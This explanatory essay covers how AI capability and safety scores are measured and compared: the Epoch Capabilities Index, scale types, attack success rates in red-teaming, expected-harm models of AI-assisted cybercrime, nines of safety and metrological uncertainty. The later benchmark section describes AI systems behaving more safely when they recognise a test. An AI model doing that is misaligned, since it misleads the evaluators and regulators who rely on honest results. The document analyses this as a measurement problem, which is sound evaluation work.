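The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, is a prominent composite index built this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They used the logistic formula, treating each benchmark as an item and putting a model's score on it in place of P. Two AI models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they did take. Because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

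Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, a Bayesian fit that produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch includes an AI model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI is not a Rasch scale. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. At an ECI of 140, a model's expected scores are 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, they are 59% and 72%. Which benchmark is harder therefore depends on the model's ECI, and this violates independence.

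*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The five-point gap is a quarter of the gap between Epoch's two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and that ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit the scale uses. The scores do not show that Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable, because that percentage depends on where the zero is. If Epoch had set the reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 74 and 69, and the lead would be 7%.

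The formula converts the gap into expected benchmark results. With the published slopes, moving from 169 to 174 raises the expected WeirdML score from about 87% to 91%, while the expected ARC-AGI score is above 99% at both values. These are predictions from the curve, not the two models' actual scores.

Epoch AI explicitly claims that the ECI is an interval scale, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues had fitted an exponential curve between their capability scores and time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. If every five-point gain doubled the time horizon,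 two successive gains of five points would be equal on the ECI, but the second would add twice as many hours as the first. Choosing between ECI points and hours is therefore a practical case of choosing between θ and an exponential function of θ, and a reader who cares about hours of work should compare hours.

Uncertainty matters for a five-point gap. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, well inside that interval. A five-point lead is more substantial than that 0.8-point difference, but judging it properly requires an interval for the difference between the two scores, whose errors may be related because they share benchmark estimates. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166.

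### Whether one dimension is enough

Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability for simplicity and acknowledged that this assumption is false. Predictions were still fairly good, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Greg Burnham of Epoch, using nearly the same data, found that two components explained most of the variation. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

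A model that leads another overall can trail it on a particular skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Including humans in the comparison makes the problem worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on the specialist science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. A single score cannot produce both orders, so the paper fits four skills instead.

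The results of a fitted model also depend on which indicators are chosen. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would not change.

A more basic limitation for a risk index is that the ECI measures only capability. A more capable system may be able to do more harm, but the ECI doesn't measure its safeguards, how readily it helps attackers or the damage that would follow. A high ECI score also doesn't establish that a system can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

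Epoch's Cyber ECI comes closer to measuring risk. Its first version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether an AI model can build an exploit for a software weakness, but an attacker must also find the weakness. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general pool. Epoch scales its domain scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one domain is advancing faster than another over the long run. The Cyber ECI still measures what a system can do when asked and leaves out how often it would refuse.

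A publisher could fit the same formula to safety tests, with harmful requests as the items, but it looks doubtful that a single trait would explain the results, given how much Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings changed with the prompts and scorers. A safe-looking response can also have two causes. A weak system may fail to explain how to make a toxin because it doesn't know, while a strong one may know and refuse. A single θ would treat the two alike, although only the strong system would become dangerous if its safeguards were removed. Separate scores for capability and compliance would avoid this, but the publisher could no longer rank every system on one line.

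### The case against forbidding averages

Most AI indices that rely on expert ratings average the coded ratings without fitting a model. Several statisticians and philosophers think Stevens' rule against comparing such averages is too strict.

The psychologist Frederic Lord satirized the rule that a scale's type limits which statistics can be used in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In the story, a retired professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the mean of their numbers with the mean of all the numbers in the machine and finds that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels, but the calculation still answers the students' question.

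It does so because the complaint is about the printed numbers themselves, and nobody in the story infers from them who plays better football. Similarly, a difference in mean ratings can be evidence that assessors treated two groups of companies differently. But concluding that one group is safer on average requires some assumption about how the ratings are spaced.

Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival. When ticket 126 won, one guest used the number as a label to see whether she had won, and then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. Another guest, with ticket 56, used the numbers as an order and concluded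 that he had come too early to win.

The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi challenges the rule against comparing group averages on ordinal scales in *Against Prohibition*. The paper uses a Bayesian analysis of when ordinal measurements can confirm a hypothesis about group averages, and concludes that such comparisons require weaker beliefs about the spacing between scale values than an interval scale does. Larroulet Philippi argues that the literature has mischaracterised even Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, its standard example of a purely ordinal scale.

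The earlier example of companies P and Q shows that comparing averages can require only a weak belief about the spacing of the ratings. P's ratings were 0, 2 and 2, and Q's were 1, 1 and 1. If the lowest rating is coded as 0, the highest as 1 and the middle one as m, P averages 2/3 and Q averages m, so P is ahead whenever m is below 2/3. A reader has to believe only that the middle rating is less than two thirds of the way up, not that it is exactly halfway. An expert who is 90% confident of that can be 90% confident that P is ahead.

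Some comparisons need no belief about spacing at all. Suppose the levels have codes v₀ < v₁ < v₂. A group's mean is

v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (share rated 1 or higher) + (v₂ − v₁) × (share rated 2).

If one group's share at or above each cut-off is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one cut-off, its mean is higher under every coding that preserves the order, because both steps in the codes are positive. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. P and Q don't meet it, because Q has the larger share rated 1 or higher and P has the larger share rated 2. Dominance shows only which mean is higher, so it cannot support a claim of "20% better".

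Despite these arguments, the spacing of a scale can still affect results. Carpentras and Quayle (2022), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, used a survey that asked more than 140,000 people five questions about trust in science. They built one score from the first three questions and another from the last three, and found a curved relation between the two. People with a 4 on the first score averaged about 4 on the second, but a 10 on the first corresponded to about 7. The curve comes from the different spacing of the two scales, and measurement noise explains why individuals scatter around it. Carpentras and Quayle also cite work from 2017 in which switching between ordinal scales reversed a statistical model's predictions. A publisher who averages ratings can address this by stating the range of spacings under which the result holds.

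### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teamers attack a system to provoke harmful behaviour, and they often report an attack success rate. This rate is a share, so it has a scale without a fitted model. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail because the rates estimate different things.

They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers must specify what counts as success, what attackers want and the circumstances in which they work. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the probabilities would be good evidence for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates accurately measure those probabilities.

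One published comparison failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The new attack sampled 392 answers per prompt and picked the most promising, whereas the older one got a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

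Repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful prompt on each attempt, while system B always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rate is 2% against A and 20% against B. With 392 attempts per prompt, the rate against A exceeds 99.9%, while the rate against B is still 20%. Which system is safer depends on how many attempts attackers get, so two exercises that allow different numbers of attempts can rank the systems differently and both be correct.

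Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered prompts, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

The second condition can fail because of the prompts. That earlier study included ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety.

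Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also create a difference between equally safe systems. If the true success probability is α, the expected rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

In one example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76% of the successes and mistakes 16% of the failures for successes, so the expected rate is 0.46. On the second, it correctly identifies 90% of the successes and mistakes 30% of the failures for successes, so the expected rate is 0.60. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

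Item response models could help when two exercises use prompts of different difficulty but share enough prompts or systems, because a fitted model can then place the results on one scale. But the model cannot recover the result of a single attempt from a published best-of-392 rate, and a judge's bias will appear as a difference between systems unless the analyst models that bias too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs.

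More data does reduce sampling error, which is a particular problem when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concentrates on this case. A system that fails on 1% of attacks has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 independent attacks without a failure. Two systems with no failures in 300 attacks may therefore have very different failure rates.

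## The view that risk should be scored in probabilities and expected harm

A failure rate estimates a probability, and risk analysts would build the whole score from such quantities. In nuclear power and aviation, they estimate how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same for advanced AI wherever modelling is possible. A developer would then publish a system's expected harm instead of an index score.

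Probability is measured on an absolute scale, and deaths and money are measured on ratio scales. Multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would cause gives its expected harm, which is also on a ratio scale. Suppose system A has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss this year and system B has a 1% chance of causing the same loss. The expected losses are $1 million and $500,000, so A's expected loss is twice B's in any currency.

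A single expected loss doesn't show whether the harm is frequent and small or rare and large. An expected loss of $1,000 could be a 50% chance of losing $2,000 or a 1% chance of losing $100,000. The software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss objects that such a figure is no more helpful than the label "medium". Analysts can avoid this problem by publishing the probabilities and the losses alongside the expected loss.

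### A worked model of AI-assisted cybercrime

AI companies use different words for the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, which makes their limits hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to translate the limits on misuse into expected harm. Their formula is

expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus a baseline without it.

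For cyberattacks, they start with ten scenarios, ranging from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They set the baseline at $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among the scenarios. To estimate what an AI model adds, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as an indicator. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so they set P at 0.60 for two of the scenarios.

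One of the two is ransomware against large companies. Its baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 10% more attempts. With a 0.60 probability of success, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Over all ten scenarios, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. To estimate the harm from each other form of release, they multiply this total by an exposure factor.

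| Form of release | Added harm per year | If the baseline is $100 billion | If the baseline is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.63 billion |
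| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Finally, Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion, taken from SB-53, California's law on frontier AI. To bring the totals below that limit, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows. But the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the model adds up damage from a year of attacks worldwide. A thousand thefts of $1 million each would reach the limit in the model, though each is far below the law's threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude.

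### Where judgement enters the model

Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as their own priors, meaning starting assumptions that better data should replace. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. The table therefore supports the claim that downloadable weights do twice the expected harm of a public interface. The claim is meaningful, but it is true only because they set the exposure factor for downloadable weights at 2.

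The success probability is also uncertain. The paper estimates it at 0.60 from the simulated network, but at only 0.084 by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, such as breaking in and moving between machines. Using 0.084 in both scenarios would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The change is modest because 73% of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crimes, which don't depend on this probability.

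How the model treats existing attackers could matter more. In the ransomware scenario, it leaves the original 50,000 attempts at a 50% success rate and applies the 60% rate only to the 5,000 new ones. If the existing attackers also used AI and reached 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The risk model may overstate net harm because it assumes that AI does not help defenders. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the high-volume crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The total therefore measures gross harm, not whether releasing the AI model would leave the world worse off overall.

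Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, where they estimate harm above $1 billion a year at every baseline they use. The claim is reasonable for gross harm. Even with the lowest baseline, their assumed numbers of extra attacks would have to be nearly 14 times too high for the total to fall below that limit. The figure for vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on exposure factors as low as 0.001 that nobody has measured.

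For biological attacks, the paper uses the same formula with casualties in place of dollars but gives no total. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, and nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. Casualties are still on a ratio scale, so "twice the expected casualties" has a definite meaning, even though nobody can yet say whether one system has twice the expected casualties of another. When the error bars are unacceptably large, Caputo and colleagues recommend describing scenarios instead.

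The paper's third risk is AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the harm from this risk, and they propose a limit on the pace of progress instead. The limit is five times the trend for at least three months, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's version of that index, the best score among its models rose 16 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview. The same gain took 357 days in the earlier period that Anterola and colleagues use as the trend. The recent rate was 2.66 times the trend, which is below the limit.

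Dividing one rate of change by another is meaningful on an interval scale, but the answer depends on the index's spacing. Suppose every five points double the time horizon, as was roughly true when Epoch AI launched its index. Both gains were 16 points, but the recent one started 23 points higher, so it added about 24 times as many hours. Under that assumption, progress measured in hours was about 65 times as fast as the trend, far above the limit. Anterola and colleagues would take the logarithm of a score that grows exponentially, which brings the ratio back to 2.66 but requires choosing to count each doubling as an equal amount of progress.

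### Harms without a common unit

An analyst needs an exchange rate to add expected deaths to expected dollar losses. Suppose system A's expected harm is 10 deaths and $20 million a year, and system B's is 4 deaths and $80 million. If the analyst values a death at $5 million, the totals are $70 million for A and $100 million for B. At $15 million per death, they are $170 million and $140 million. A is the worse system whenever the analyst values a death at more than $10 million.

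Governments publish values of this kind for economic analysis, but accident data can't show that any of them is correct, because choosing one is a value judgement. Anterola and colleagues keep biological harm in casualties partly to avoid what they call "a contestable conversion parameter". Other harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are even harder to convert. Caputo and colleagues consider such damage inherently qualitative, so an analyst would first have to decide what to count as one unit of it.

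An alternative is to rank harms by severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels. The levels are ordinal, so an average severity depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose one month has three incidents at the second level, and another has two at the lowest level and one at the fourth. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, both months average 2. If the lowest level instead scores 1 and each level above it scores ten times the one below, the first month averages 10 and the second 334.

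The order within each category also doesn't show whether a Catastrophic psychological harm is as bad as a Catastrophic harm of another kind. Counts avoid both problems, so "twice as many incidents at the top level" is meaningful, but only as a statement about reports. People submit reports voluntarily, so the count can double just because more people are reporting. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

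### The unit and the attribute

A number can have a well-defined unit and still not measure what its readers care about. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, converts a violation rate into a grade, and that rate is the share of a particular set of prompts that get unsafe answers. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts, 10 asking for insults and 10 asking for help with weapons. An update that stops either kind of unsafe answer halves the rate from 2% to 1%, but stopping the insults hardly changes the number of deaths to expect, while stopping the help with weapons removes nearly all of them. Risk would be proportional to the rate only if the test prompts matched the mix that real users send and each kind of unsafe answer did the same harm on average.

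The time horizon has a more familiar unit, hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and estimated each AI system's horizon from a fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a system with a 50% horizon of h hours has an 80% horizon of

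h × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This follows from the logistic formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because a clock supplies the difficulty, the horizon has a fixed zero, and "twice the horizon" is meaningful in a way that "twice the ECI" is not.

The ranking can still depend on the success rate that a reader requires. A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. One with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 2 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, so it ranks below the first system at 50% but above it at 80%. The fitting method also affects the estimates. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

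*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's earlier plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and that its November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The test results fit equally well whether capability is proportional to the hours or to their logarithm. In the first case, each four-month doubling would add as much capability as all earlier AI progress combined. In the second, every doubling would add the same amount, so progress would be steady.

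At four months per doubling, horizons grow eightfold in a year. Progress over the same period looks different on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America also describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Over about a year, the models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Those verdicts are ordinal, so they cannot show whether this skill also grew eightfold.

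A horizon's hours refer to the human labour that an AI system replaces. METR (2026) stresses that they do not measure how long the system can work on its own, and the system usually works much faster than a person. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, so a claim that another model has twice Opus 4.5's horizon can be meaningful even if the data can't show whether it is true.

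METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured time saved directly, but on only one task. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This ratio refers to working time an employer would save on that task.

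### Nines of safety

Success rates of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same, although failures are ten times as common at the first. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a unit for such cases in *Nines of safety* (2021):

nines of safety = −log₁₀(probability of failure).

A 90% chance of safety is one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines need not be whole, and a 50% chance is about 0.3 nines.

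Taking the logarithm preserves the order of systems by safety but changes how improvements compare. Going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts the failure rate by 9 percentage points, while going from 99% to 99.9% cuts it by 0.9 points. Each improvement adds one nine, because each makes failure ten times rarer. If every failure does the same amount of harm, the first improvement prevents ten times as much expected harm as the second.

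Ratios of nines also differ from ratios of failure probabilities. Going from one nine to two makes failure ten times rarer, while going from two to four makes it 100 times rarer. "Twice as many nines" therefore doesn't mean half as many failures, but it is still meaningful because doubling the nines squares the probability of failure. Adding a second, equally good safeguard has this effect if the two fail independently.

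Averaging nines can rank two systems in the opposite order from averaging their failure probabilities. Suppose system A fails 1% of the time in every setting, so it always has two nines. System B fails 10% of the time in half of its settings and 0.01% of the time in the other half, so it has one nine in the first half and four in the second, for an average of 2.5. B has more nines on average, but it fails about five times as often as A overall. An analyst who wants to estimate expected harm has to convert nines into probabilities before averaging.

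*Upper bounds on tolerable risk* uses the base-10 logarithm of the odds of safety, a measure similar to nines. At 99.99% safety, both measures are about 4. They diverge as the risk grows, and at 50% the log-odds are zero.

A number of nines also needs a stated exposure, because it falls as more people face a risk or face it for longer. If a system has a 0.1% chance of failing on any one day and the days are independent, it has three nines for one day, about two for ten days and about one for a hundred. Similarly, a daily probability is not comparable with a yearly one, even though probabilities are on an absolute scale.

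High numbers of nines usually come from a calculation, because nobody can run enough tests to observe such rare failures. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, which is nine nines. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is about one in 100,000, or five nines. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw.

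### Averaging a panel's probabilities

Many AI risks have no accident record, so publishers ask experts. A publisher can defend this by asking for credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and averaging them. Unlike an average of coded ratings, the result is still on the probability scale. Suppose two accidents cannot both happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 10% and 20%, and another gives 30% and 10%, so the averages are 20% and 15%. The experts put the chance of either accident at 30% and 40%, which average 35%, the sum of the two separate averages. Because these averages don't depend on an arbitrary coding, the claim that the panel thinks one accident is twice as likely as another is either true or false.

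This defence requires a question with a definite answer, such as whether a system will cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year. If experts instead rate a system's risk from 0 to 100, dividing the ratings by 100 does not turn them into probabilities.

The scale also doesn't determine how to average experts' estimates. Suppose three experts give system B failure probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The ordinary mean is 3.7%. Averaging their nines (one, two and three) gives two nines, or 1%. If all three experts give system A a failure probability of 2%, B is riskier than A by the first method and safer by the second. The ordinary mean gives more influence to the most worried expert, and a publisher who uses it should be able to justify that choice.

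Averaging at different points in a calculation can also change the result. Suppose an attack needs two stages to succeed, and two experts estimate the probability that the first succeeds and the probability that the second succeeds if the first does. One expert answers 90% and 10%, and the other answers 10% and 90%, so both put the whole attack at 9%. Averaging their estimates for the whole attack gives 9%, but averaging their estimates for each stage and then multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

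A panel's credences may also be inaccurate. When outcomes are frequent, a publisher can check whether events the panel rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. The publisher cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the panel gives one system a 4% chance of causing such a catastrophe and another 2%, "twice as likely" correctly describes the panel's opinion, but the actual chances could be in a different ratio or even the opposite order.

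## The view that AI scores need reference standards and stated uncertainty

If a panel puts one system's chance of causing a catastrophe at 4% and another's at 2% without saying how far off either number might be, metrologists would regard both numbers as incomplete. Their standard definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which is run by eight international organisations. According to its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a measurement result usually consists of a measured value and its uncertainty, the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring.

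On this view, anyone who claims that system A is safer than system B must show that the two systems' scores measure the same quantity, trace back to the same reference and differ by more than their uncertainty can explain.

### What a comparison requires

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) requires a description of the measurand to include the state of the object. A steel rod is longer at 23°C than at 20°C, so if the measurand is its length at 20°C, a laboratory that measures the rod at 23°C has to correct the result. "The violation rate of system A" is an incomplete description because it omits the prompts, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the rule for calling an answer unsafe.

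A vague measurand can mislead readers even when the arithmetic is right. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the benchmark puts the "potential-harm burden" of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. But the formula multiplies the shortcomings of the responses by each platform's estimated reach (59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude). OpenAI's model has about 20 times the reach but only 14 times the burden, so its burden per conversation is lower. The ratio may help a regulator decide which platform to examine first, but it does not show which model responds better.

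A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. A laboratory calibrates an instrument by comparing its readings with the known values of a standard. For example, an inspector may check a shop's scales with weights that a laboratory has compared with a national standard. Results that trace to a common reference are comparable even when they differ enormously in size. JCGM's example is the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which are comparable if both trace to the metre. Two violation rates from different judges are both percentages, but they have no such common reference.

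A traceable result can still be too uncertain for a given purpose, or contain a mistake. The last step is therefore to compare the difference between two results with the uncertainty of that difference.

### Quantities defined by a test

The reference can be a procedure instead of a unit such as the metre. Rockwell hardness, which Stanley Rockwell invented in a ball-bearing factory in 1919, is the usual example. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, explains how it works. On the C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a force of 98 newtons and records the depth. It raises the force to 1,471 newtons, holds it there, returns to 98 newtons and records the depth again. If the depth has increased by h millimetres, the hardness is

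100 − h/0.002.

An increase of 0.08 mm in indentation depth gives a Rockwell hardness of 60, and an increase of 0.14 mm gives 30. The first metal isn't twice as hard as the second, because the scale's zero is just the value the formula gives for an increase of 0.2 mm. Nobody can measure Rockwell hardness independently of the test, because the test defines it.

JCGM classifies Rockwell C hardness as ordinal, along with the octane number of petrol and earthquake strength on the Richter scale. The depth h is a length, and lengths are on a ratio scale, but equal differences in depth need not correspond to equal differences in resistance to wear, or in anything else engineers want from a hard metal. Similarly, a violation rate may be only ordinal as a measure of safety.

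An ordinal scale is enough for many contracts and safety rules. *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* describes Rockwell tests as satisfactory for deciding whether to accept commercial shipments. A buyer can require bearings with a hardness of at least 60, and a safety rule can set a minimum for bolts. Both requirements use only the order of the numbers, but everyone has to run the same test, because even how long a machine holds each force affects the result. Laboratories check their machines on metal blocks of known hardness.

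The test is useful because hardness correlates with properties such as tensile strength and wear resistance. A safety benchmark would need similar evidence that systems with lower scores cause less harm in use.

### How far a safety benchmark could work this way

A publisher could fix the prompts, settings, judge and scoring rule, give the procedure a version number, and report "2% on version 1". Buyers could then rank systems by this score or set a limit on it, without claiming that a system scoring 2% is half as dangerous as one scoring 4%. Such a procedure is harder to maintain for AI systems than a hardness test is for materials.

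Unlike steel, an AI system can be trained on a test's published prompts, either deliberately or because the prompts were in data from the web. The score may then improve more than the system's behaviour in use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of contamination can produce misleadingly good benchmark results. Keeping the prompts secret reduces the problem but prevents other laboratories from repeating the test. As a compromise, the publisher could disclose the rule for generating prompts and draw a new secret sample for each test. The score would vary a little between samples, and the stated uncertainty would have to include that variation.

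Automated judges need checking too, because a provider can update the AI model that acts as the judge. The equivalent of a hardness block would be a fixed set of answers whose verdicts experts had agreed on. Each laboratory would run its judge on this set and publish the error rates. The set would have to be fairly large for those rates to be precise. In the trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 answers, but with so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%.

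Testing an AI system can change its behaviour if the system notices the test, just as measuring a physical object can change the object. A voltmeter draws current from a battery, which lowers the voltage between the battery's terminals. An engineer can correct the reading using the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, but testers have no comparable formula for an AI system that becomes more cautious when it recognises a test.

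Suppose system A recognises 60% of the prompts as tests. It answers 1% of those unsafely and 5% of the others, so its measured rate of unsafe answers is 2.6%. System B recognises only 10% of the prompts as tests. It answers 1% of those unsafely and 4% of the others, so its measured rate is 3.7%. If neither system suspects a test in ordinary use and the prompts are otherwise alike, the true rates are 5% for A and 4% for B. A therefore appears safer than B when it is actually less safe, even though both took the same test.

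"Unsafe" also needs a precise definition. JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from describing the measured quantity in limited detail, and treats it as the minimum uncertainty any measurement can achieve. If the quantity is described only as "the share of unsafe answers", definitional uncertainty accounts for most of the eightfold gap between Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers, and more testing cannot reduce it. Specifying one scorer would remove most of this uncertainty, but the result would then apply only to that scorer's definition of "unsafe".

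### An uncertainty budget for a violation rate

An uncertainty budget lists the sources of uncertainty in a result, their sizes and how they combine. A laboratory can estimate some of these sizes from repeated measurements and others from outside information, such as a calibration certificate.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A tester sends 500 harmful prompts to a system four times each, and an automated judge marks 12.6% of the 2,000 answers as unsafe. Experts have also checked the judge on 100 unsafe answers, of which it caught 90%, and on 200 safe answers, of which it wrongly marked 4% as unsafe. Solving Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the true rate gives

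(0.126 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.10.

The corrected violation rate is therefore 10%. Its uncertainty has four sources, each expressed as a standard deviation in percentage points:

- **Prompt sampling.** Some prompts nearly always get an unsafe answer and others almost never do. If the prompts' individual rates have a standard deviation of 22 points, the average over 500 prompts has an uncertainty of 22/√500, or 1.0 point.
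- **Repeated runs.** The same prompt can get a different answer or verdict next time. If this variation has a standard deviation of 31 points per run after the correction, 2,000 runs leave an uncertainty of 31/√2,000, or 0.7 points.
- **Judge error.** The experts checked a limited number of answers, so the judge's two error rates are themselves uncertain. Together they add 1.5 points, mostly from the rate of false alarms.
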